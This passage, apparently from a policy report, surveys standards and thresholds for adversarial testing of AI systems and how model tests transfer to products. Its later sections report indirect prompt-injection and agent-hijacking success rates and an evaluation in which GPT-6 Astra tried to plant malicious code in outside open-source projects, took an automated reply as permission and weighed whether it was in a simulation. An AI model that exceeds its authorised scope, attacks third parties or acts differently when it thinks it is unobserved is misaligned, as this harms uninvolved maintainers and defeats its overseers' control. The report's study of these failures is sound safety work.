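In words, the output stays the same for every change to the input no larger than the stated bound. The double bars stand for the size of the change, which the tester can measure in different ways. One common measure is the largest change to any single number in the input.

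Suppose the bank's classifier looks at only two numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 10. They are the applicant's income, a, and existing debt, b. It calculates

score = 2a − 3b + 2

and approves the loan if the score is above zero. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 4 scores 8 − 12 + 2 = −2, so the classifier refuses.

If the applicant can falsify each number by at most ε = 0.3, the most helpful change is to raise income to 4.3 and lower debt to 3.7. The score is then 8.6 − 11.1 + 2 = −0.5, so the classifier still refuses the loan, and no other change within the bound would reverse that decision. With ε = 0.5, the best change gives an income of 4.5, a debt of 3.5 and a score of 0.5, and the bank approves the loan. The refusal is safe up to ε = 0.4, where the best possible score is exactly zero.

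This proof covers every possible application within the bound, which no list of test cases could do. Such a proof is much harder to produce for a real neural network, because the score doesn't follow one simple formula. The software may run out of time or prove a smaller bound than the true one. Testers usually repeat the calculation for many inputs and report the share for which they can prove that the decision won't change.

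But the definition requires only that the answer stay the same, even if it is wrong, so a classifier that refuses everybody is perfectly robust. The definition also doesn't cover changes larger than ε. A fraudster who invents a well-paid job would go far beyond a bound of 0.4. Somebody therefore has to choose ε, and a sensible value for the bank would depend on how far applicants can misstate their finances before its other checks catch them.

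No comparable bound exists for prompts to a language model. A tester can count how many words have changed, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses it, while rewriting the whole sentence may leave its meaning intact. An attacker also does not have to stay close to any ordinary message, since a hostile prompt can be as long and strange as the system will accept.

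Written advice is also harder to compare than loan decisions, because two pages can differ in every word and be equally useful to a criminal. Researchers have proved guarantees for narrow kinds of change to the input, such as replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list, but those guarantees don't apply when an attacker can write anything.

The same difference appears in prEN 18282, which defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" but defines prompt injection by its purpose, with no limit on its size. Testers of a language model therefore have to try a sample of attacks and count how many succeed.

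### Voluntary guidance on testing

A second international series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers AI testing more generally. Portail Qualité listed it as under development in July 2026. Part 7 is on red-teaming, but only its title and a general description of its subject are freely available. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it will set minimum requirements for testers or only describe good practice. JTC 21 considers relevant international standards for adoption in Europe, which gives Part 7 a possible route into EU law.

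ETSI, another European standards organisation, has already finished a broader standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and one of them concerns testing. As part of a security assessment, developers must test the models and systems they release. The organisation that operates a system must also test it before deployment, with the developer's support. The standard recommends using independent testers whose skills match the system.

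The ETSI standard is close to what supporters of a wide scope want, because its requirements do not depend on training compute or a list of sensitive uses. It would also require the bank to test its finished assistant, which the AI Act does not. But the standard is voluntary and sets no pass mark. Since the Commission has cited only EN 18286 under the AI Act, following the ETSI standard gives the bank no presumption of conformity.

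In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance in several documents. Its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and describes known defences and their limits. Testers can use it to choose which attacks to try, but it doesn't set criteria for passing or failing a system.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, from 2024, gives more direct advice. It suggests red-teaming to assess resistance to attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning, and to see whether people could abuse the system to attack other systems. The same exercise would therefore look for failures of the bank's assistant and for help it might give a criminal. The profile is broader than prEN 18282 in this respect, but it is voluntary. NIST's draft guidelines on misuse cover dangerous capabilities in more depth, but only for dual-use foundation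 models.

### China's pass marks

China has published the kind of numbers that the European and American texts lack. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which providers use in security assessments of services offered to the public. An annex lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable content in services where mistakes are especially serious, such as medical information.

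The provider has to build three banks of questions and test the model on a random sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

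If the bank offered its assistant to the public in mainland China and used the smallest permitted samples, the assistant could pass despite giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refusing 15 of the 300 it should answer. The third question bank is useful because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the second. Its questions must touch on sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by blocking those subjects.

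Reviewers must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable, which allows up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000.

These rules show that a standard can set exact test sizes and pass marks even for a technology as changeable as generative AI. Companies know what they have to do, and an official can check whether they have done it. But the test is a weak measure of resistance to attack, because it uses a prepared bank of questions instead of red-teaming. The provider writes the bank, so it can also train the model to do well on those questions. The scoring also treats an answer that could get somebody killed the same as one that infringes a trademark.

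How much a 90% score proves about the model's other answers is a statistical question. The Chinese authorities have kept to this general approach, and a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

### Tests graded by the attacker's strength

The meaning of a score also depends on who was attacking. A system that resists 90% of attempts by amateurs may be unable to resist a foreign intelligence service. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, therefore want red-teaming specifications to state how strong an attacker the testers must imitate.

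They use a scale of "operational capacity" that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for judging the risk that somebody steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists its five levels:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
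| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations |
| OC5 | The top cyber-capable institutions in their highest-priority operations |

For each level from OC3 to OC5, the specifications would set the testers' expertise, the team size, the length of the exercise and how much inside access the team starts with, so a company could not hire two people for a week and claim to have tested its defences against a hostile state. The specifications would also set repair deadlines, for example two weeks for an urgent fault and four weeks for a high-priority one, and require testers to check that the repair worked.

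According to Gekker and colleagues, companies can generally buy red-teaming that imitates OC3 attackers and some at OC4, though it is often expensive. No commercial service can fully imitate OC5, so at that level the specifications would have to compensate by giving testers knowledge and access that a state might obtain through spying.

The proposal came from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They ranked it second for cost-effectiveness but did not include it among their ten most important priorities. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI laboratories and could profit from such specifications. They disclose this affiliation, and independent reviewers at RAND looked for signs that it had influenced the recommendations. The claim that nobody can sell a full OC5 test does little to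 promote Irregular's services.

The proposal is about protecting AI companies from theft and sabotage, not about whether a product gives wrong answers or helps a criminal. The bank could still borrow the idea for its classifier. Loan fraud attracts organised criminals and dishonest employees, so a test at OC3 would make sense, while one at OC5 would waste money. The draft standard prEN 18282 at least has a heading on what the attacker knows, but an attacker's strength also depends on time, money and skill.

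Grading tests for misuse would need a different scale. A lone biologist who can't hack would rank near the bottom of RAND's list, but could be among the most dangerous people to ask a model about pathogens. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that rates individuals and groups separately on their skills in AI and biology. The paper also reports finding no previous attempt to standardise the analysis of attackers across both cyber misuse and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

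### What the texts cover and what they lack

None of the texts below combines a legal duty, testing against an attacker who adapts, and a published pass mark. The Chinese requirements come closest, but they don't include testing against an adaptive attacker.

| Text | Who or what it covers | What it contains on adversarial testing | What is missing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
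| EN 18286 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Quality management, which includes having procedures for testing | Attacks and pass marks | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | High-risk AI systems; optional for others | Headings on adversarial, confidentiality and red-team testing, with acceptance criteria | Dangerous capabilities; the testing requirements are not public | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |
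| prEN 18229-5 | No public scope | Nothing public | Everything except the title | Begun in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Neural networks | Methods for assessing robustness, including formal proofs | A required level of robustness; a usable bound for prompts | Published; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | AI systems generally | A part on red-teaming | Public detail on methods or minimum requirements | In development as of July 2026 |
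| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems generally | Security testing by the developer and the operator | Pass marks; presumption of conformity under the AI Act | Published; voluntary |
| NIST's taxonomy and Generative AI Profile | AI developers and users | Classes of attack; suggestions for red-teaming, including for abuse | Pass marks and any duty to test | Published; voluntary |
| EU tests for general-purpose models | Advanced general-purpose models | Planned common tests for cyber risks | A request for standards; common tests for other risks | Consortium appointed |
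| China's TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Generative services offered to the public | Question banks with minimum sizes and pass marks | Attackers who adapt; weighting by severity | In use |
| Proposal in *AI Security Priorities* | Companies that develop advanced AI | Red-teaming graded from OC3 to OC5 | Product failures and misuse by customers | Proposal only |

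## Whether training compute and capability pick out the systems that need testing

Lawmakers have to decide which models a testing standard covers. The EU decides this by training compute, as the United States did until 2025. Compute is a good basis for a testing duty only if the models above the threshold are the ones that would do serious harm without testing. On the evidence so far, a compute threshold covers many of the most capable models when they first appear but misses models of similar ability that appear a few months later. Training compute also doesn't indicate how much harm an ordinary system, such as a credit-scoring classifier, could do.

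### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is easy to count. For a language model, the usual approximation of the total number of training operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A developer that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25 and the model would be over the threshold.

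The developer can estimate both numbers before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this as a strength of compute, and adds that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute and that data centre operators might be able to verify the figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a threshold can therefore trigger a risk assessment before a training run begins, whereas a test needs a model. The same paper says the burden should stay low because only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

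Capability also tends to rise with training compute when other things are equal. Meta released two versions of its Llama 2 model on the same day in 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the larger version took about five times as much compute as the smaller. The larger version scores 113 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the smaller scores 105.

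### Where compute and capability part

Models often differ in more than training compute, so one trained with less can be more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI probably made a better model with less compute. Developers first train a model on a large amount of general text, then refine it in post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for general training as for post-training. New post-training methods then taught models to reason through problems, and Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer use about a tenth as much compute on general training without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of general training plus $2 million of post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million plus $2 million.

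A ranking by compute can put the weaker model first, as it did with these two GPT models. The reversal may have been temporary, since Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Both GPT models were probably above the EU threshold, so this case isn't evidence that the threshold misses capable models.

A selection from Epoch's data is more damaging to a fixed threshold.

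| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No estimate | 158 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about level with xAI's Grok 4, although by these estimates Moonshot used little more than 1% as much compute. A threshold of 10^25 includes GPT-4 and leaves out two models that score at least 20 points higher. Moving the threshold doesn't help much. At 10^26, the main figure in Executive Order 14110, it would leave out GPT-5, which was OpenAI's best model when it came out. At 4 × 10^24, it would include both Chinese models, but also Meta's Llama 4 Scout,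 which scores only 131.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to it. Raising the threshold would exempt many weak models, but also more of the strong ones that were trained efficiently.

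Outsiders can no longer check which models are above the threshold, because Epoch has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models released in 2026. A regulator could still demand the figures, but would first have to decide what compute to count. Epoch asks whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its training text. The answer could move a model across the threshold even though its capabilities stay the same.

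Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a model. Lyptus Research measured cyber ability by how long a task would take a human expert. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, with no change in its training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes extra computation when running a model as one of four ways to get frontier ability from a model below the threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model. Ansari still considers training compute useful for a first screening, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reaches much the same view.

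### How long a capability stays above the threshold

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large clusters of monitored chips, and models trained below the threshold must not become dangerous. Measurements of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best available evidence on the second condition.

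Between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch. Epoch counted an open model as caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher increased the lag to six months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber ability.

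These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's estimate of four months would then become nearly eight. Closed laboratories also leave some of their best models unreleased.

The open-weight lag is only an indirect measure of how long a capability takes to reach models that nobody has to test, because an open model can be above the threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro allows a more direct comparison. Epoch estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% below the EU threshold, though the estimate could easily be off by more than 3%. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found V4-Pro comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. It did much worse on a simulated attack on a company network,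 which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test it fell short even of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5 and was released seven months before V4-Pro.

Suppose a developer releases a covered model with a new cyber skill on 1 January, after testing it and adding safeguards. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a downloadable model with a similar skill will appear between May and August. Nobody has to test that model if it is below the threshold, and AISI found that the safeguards on recent open models barely hindered its evaluators. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reaches the same conclusion for policy, that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

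That is a serious problem for a rule meant to ensure that every dangerous model has tested safeguards, but a smaller one for a rule meant to give warning. If the January test reveals the new skill, software companies and hospitals have a few months to repair their systems before the skill spreads. Supporters of the narrow view can defend a compute threshold for that reason, but they would need another rule for the models that arrive in May.

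### Capability as the guide

Measuring a model's capabilities identifies its potential for misuse more directly than measuring its training compute. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the best models progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to, in 2025, tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen.

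Open models did not match those jumps in later tests. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Moonshot's Kimi K3 then overtook it, but was also far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A rule covering a handful of models would therefore have covered most of the danger from the most advanced cyber skills, at least for some months.

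EU law already makes capability the deciding test. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", so the Commission could designate a model such as Kimi K2.5 without changing the threshold. But the Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. On a strict reading, a model six months behind the frontier might not qualify even if it were more dangerous than anything that existed when the Act became law. If the aim is to prevent a particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon, a fixed level of capability makes more sense than a comparison with the current leaders.

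### What incident records show

Much of the recorded harm from AI comes from systems with very little general ability, so capability alone does not identify the systems that need testing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of well over a thousand cases, includes the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 and the wrongful arrest of a man by Detroit police in 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to a thief. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring program to select families for checks on childcare benefits, and it wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. No compute threshold in force or proposed would have covered any of these systems.

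None of the three cases involved an attacker, so, like Michigan's benefits program, they support ordinary testing and a right of appeal more than red-teaming. Fraud with synthetic video is more relevant because it does involve an attacker. In 2024, criminals used fake images of colleagues on a video call to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, a fraud that doesn't require a frontier language model.

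The most capable models have caused incidents too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Both cases involved a kind of autonomous attack that a credit-scoring classifier could not carry out.

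The number of cases on each side is a poor basis for deciding which side is right. The database depends heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a famous chatbot than about a scoring program at a regional lender, whose customers may never learn that a program turned them down. A closed developer can watch how people use its model and report abuse, as Anthropic did, but nobody monitors a model that a criminal has downloaded, so the records probably miss misuse of open models. The records also rarely show how many systems of each kind were in use, so nobody can calculate which kind does more harm per system. The catastrophes that worry supporters of the narrow view have not happened, but that is to be expected whether the risk is small or merely new.

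### Specialised biology models

Models trained on DNA or proteins are the hardest case, because they might contribute to very severe harm even when trained with modest compute. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, can generate DNA sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and the developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the formula above, training took 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

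Even a lower EU threshold would probably not cover Evo 2. The Commission's guidelines identify general-purpose models partly by whether they can generate language, or images or video from text, and Evo 2 can't do any of these. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Executive Order 14110 handled such models better because it set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data. Evo 2 used about 22 times that amount, but President Trump revoked the order a month before the model was released.

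The danger such models pose is uncertain. A chatbot can explain a laboratory technique to a novice, and AISI finds that leading general-purpose models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. A DNA model is of little use to a novice, but it might let a skilled biologist design something that does not exist in nature. In 2025, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked. For safety, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. AISI's work on protein models suggests that further training by somebody else may undo that kind of filtering.

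A lower compute threshold for biology would cover Evo 2, but also many harmless tools for studying enzymes or crops. The training data and the model's function are probably better guides to which models need testing. A regulator could ask whether a model was trained on data from viruses that infect people, and whether it can design new sequences or only classify existing ones. Both questions can be answered before release, and neither depends on the model being large, general or popular.

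### Other ways to choose

The table applies the main alternatives to four systems. The revenue row uses the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's framework.

| Trigger | Closed frontier model (GPT-5.5) | Efficient open model (Kimi K2.5) | DNA model (Evo 2) | Bank's credit-scoring classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 | Probably covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Capability test | Covered | Depends on the cut-off | Covered only if the test includes biological design | Missed |
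| Developer's revenue | Covered | Depends on the company's income | Probably missed | Missed |
| Number of users | Covered | Hard to count downloads | Missed | Missed, unless loan applicants count |
| Designation by a regulator | Covered | Covered if the regulator acts in time | Only if the law includes specialised models | Only if the law includes ordinary systems |
| Listed uses | Missed until it has a listed use | Depends on the product | Missed | Covered |

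A capability test is the most direct trigger for adversarial testing. Regulators would have to test models to find out which ones need further testing, but the first test can be cheap. AISI paid roughly $85 to run Claude Opus 4.5 once through a simulated network attack and estimates that a run with V4-Pro would cost $1.19 at its developer's prices. Building the simulation costs far more, but evaluators can reuse it. Regulators could run such tests on many models and save skilled red-teamers for those with high scores. They would have to set a fixed token budget, since the result for GPT-5.3 Codex more than tripled when the budget rose fivefold.

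The American framework under Executive Order 14409 uses a cyber benchmark in roughly this way, but The Next Web reports that it so far does not cover open models. The exemption leaves out the models that developers can control least after release, and a better benchmark would not fix that.

A developer's revenue indicates whether it can pay for testing but has little to do with how dangerous its models are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers generic thresholds based on the developer undesirable in current conditions. Revenue may still be a reasonable way to decide who pays, with public money for small developers whose models need testing.

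The number of users better indicates the scale of possible harm, because a fault in an assistant with 100 million users matters more than the same fault in one with a hundred. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, or JRC (2025), published six expert reports on classifying general-purpose models, which included work on reach as a criterion for systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Reach does not identify a dangerous model that only a few specialists use.

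Designation can correct the mistakes of any formula if officials have the staff and information to act within the four to seven months that matter. Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, suggested tiers of testing that would be based on risk and system size and change over time, with light tests for many models and labour-intensive ones for few. Under such a scheme, regulators could use compute to decide who must notify them, a short capability test to decide which models go to red-teamers, and a separate list to cover biology models. The credit-scoring classifier would still need a rule based on its use, because nothing about the model itself shows that it is used to decide who gets a loan.

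Better incident records could narrow the disagreement. For each case, investigators would need to record the model, its training compute, its capability score at the time, how the system was used, how many people were exposed, whether an attacker was involved, and whether adversarial testing could plausibly have found the fault. If severe attacks clustered in the newest models and spread to smaller ones after a lag, a capability-based duty with exemptions that expire quickly would look right. A use-based duty would have a much stronger case if the damage depended on use and exposure regardless of the model's capability. Such records would be least useful for biological weapons, where a single case could be catastrophic, so regulators will have to rely on near misses and controlled studies of how much help a model gives.

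## Whether a test of a model holds for the products built on it

After a developer tests a model, a bank might build a customer assistant on it by giving it instructions, connecting it to the account database and perhaps training it further. If the test results still apply to the assistant, a testing rule limited to the most capable models would also protect the bank's customers. Otherwise, somebody has to test the assistant itself.

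The evidence so far suggests that tests of what a model can do carry over to products fairly well, while tests of how it behaves often don't. But most of the studies compare several models in one setting, and very few compare one model in several products.

### What the bank changes

Each thing the bank adds can make the assistant safer or more dangerous.

| Addition | How it can lower risk | How it can raise risk |
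|---|---|---|
| System instructions, which the customer doesn't see | Limit the assistant to account questions | Leave its limits vague |
| Filters on messages and replies | Block a harmful reply that the model would have given | Give the bank false confidence if attackers can get past them |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on the bank's own examples | Strengthen refusals | Weaken refusals by accident |
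| Connected data | Replace guesses with facts from the bank's records | Add secrets to leak and hostile text to read |
| Tools | Let the assistant pass a hard case to staff | Turn a bad answer into a harmful action |
| Permission to act | Require a person's approval before money moves | Let a mistake take effect at once |

Fine-tuning is the least obvious of these dangers, because training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. In one experiment in *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on a general collection of instructions and answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused only 60.5% to 65.5% of harmful requests from three standard test sets, which the paper calls a substantial decline. The paper also proposes a training method that preserves refusals much better but slightly reduces performance on the new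 task. A bank that knows about the problem can therefore fine-tune a model without doing this much damage.

Testing one fine-tuned copy of a model may not show how the next one will behave. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five similarly fine-tuned copies of a model and found that chance differences in training changed how harmful their answers were. A bank that retrains its assistant every month would therefore need to repeat at least part of the test each time.

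Refusal rates are an imperfect measure of this damage. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied with requests more often than they gave harmful answers, because some of the answers they gave were safe. A drop in refusals can therefore exaggerate the harm. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* points out that a model can refuse most requests and answer the rest very badly.

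### Agents that read and act

Connecting an assistant to outside data gives attackers another way to attack it. If the assistant reads customers' emails, an attacker can put hostile instructions in an email without using the assistant directly. This is called indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking when it makes an agent act for the attacker.

Public red-teaming competitions provide the largest samples of such attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents built on 22 models break their rules. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 7.8% of the time when attackers used their own messages and 29.8% of the time when they went through data from third parties. The two groups of attacks were not matched, so the connection to outside data may not explain the whole difference.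 Still, a developer that tested the model only as a chatbot would have missed the more successful route.

A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Attackers succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

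The same model could be much more vulnerable in one kind of product than in another. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer through the screen, but in 8.9% when it called software tools directly. Claude Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable when operating a computer, with a success rate for attackers of 1.1% compared with 0.6% when calling tools. Across all the models together, however, attackers succeeded less often against computer use (3.1%) than against tool calling (4.8%), so a regulator could not have relied on the overall rates to tell which use was more vulnerable for either of these two models.

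These percentages don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. The attackers could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real criminals usually lack. The attackers also chose which models and scenarios to spend time on, and the scenarios differed between kinds of product. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

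They also compared success rates with the models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge. More capable models seemed slightly harder to hijack, but the relationship was weak and could easily have been chance. A rule that selects models by capability may therefore do little to find the products that outsiders can most easily hijack.

A model that refuses to describe something harmful may still do it when given tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts, some of which asked for a written answer while others let the model call a tool. In the worst cases, models with tools complied with as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that a model could refuse in words while making the forbidden tool call. If the bank's assistant told a customer that it could not change her address and changed it anyway, it would pass a test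 that checked only its replies.

### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a result can depend on how a single model is configured. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. The instructions named the computers it could attack, but the internet also appeared reachable. The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Other AI models simulated everything outside GPT-6 Astra, so no real system was at risk.

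Astra tried to get malicious code into an outside open-source project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. For all these Astra runs, AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. Souly and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked much of it.

So the 29% describes how the model behaves if the filters fail or somebody runs it without them, and is not an estimate for the public product. AISI has said that the conditions in other cyber tests without filters do not reflect how the public gets access. The team published no matching runs with the classifiers on, so nobody outside can tell how much protection the classifiers add.

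The result also depended on the instructions. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early testing, Astra went all the way to the malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra did so in 4 of 49. AISI put the sentence in the user's message, but a company could put it in its system instructions. That is a large improvement, but 4 runs in 49 is still too many for an agent with real internet access.

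Permission mattered too. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator at least once whether it could take a specific action in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A product in which an employee reads the question and says no might produce a very different result, while one that runs overnight and sends the same automated reply might produce a similar one.

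The main doubt about the test is whether Astra detected that its surroundings were simulated. Its output often discussed the possibility and sometimes gave it as a reason for attacking, so Astra might be more careful with real targets. But it also attacked targets that its output had earlier described as probably real, and it broke its instructions either way.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round, finding Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports that one of OpenAI's simulations produced 34 serious warnings for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one for every 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. Both rankings can be correct, because the two organisations tested different situations. A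 customer who read only one could choose the wrong model for the job. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Switching off filters is much easier to defend when the aim is to measure ability. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12 and that the tested versions lacked the guardrails of the public ones. The public versions still have this ability behind their guardrails, so every company that builds on them has reason to know about it.

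Even so, a model's test result is closer to a minimum than to a fixed measure of what it can do. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. A product built on the model may supply any of these.

### Faults outside the model

Some faults appear only when testers attack the finished product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how NIST's CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July 2025. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system fitted together, and the team later attacked the version that OpenAI had released.

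The team found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker. It then found that an attacker could combine them with agent hijacking to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time, despite several AI-based protections.

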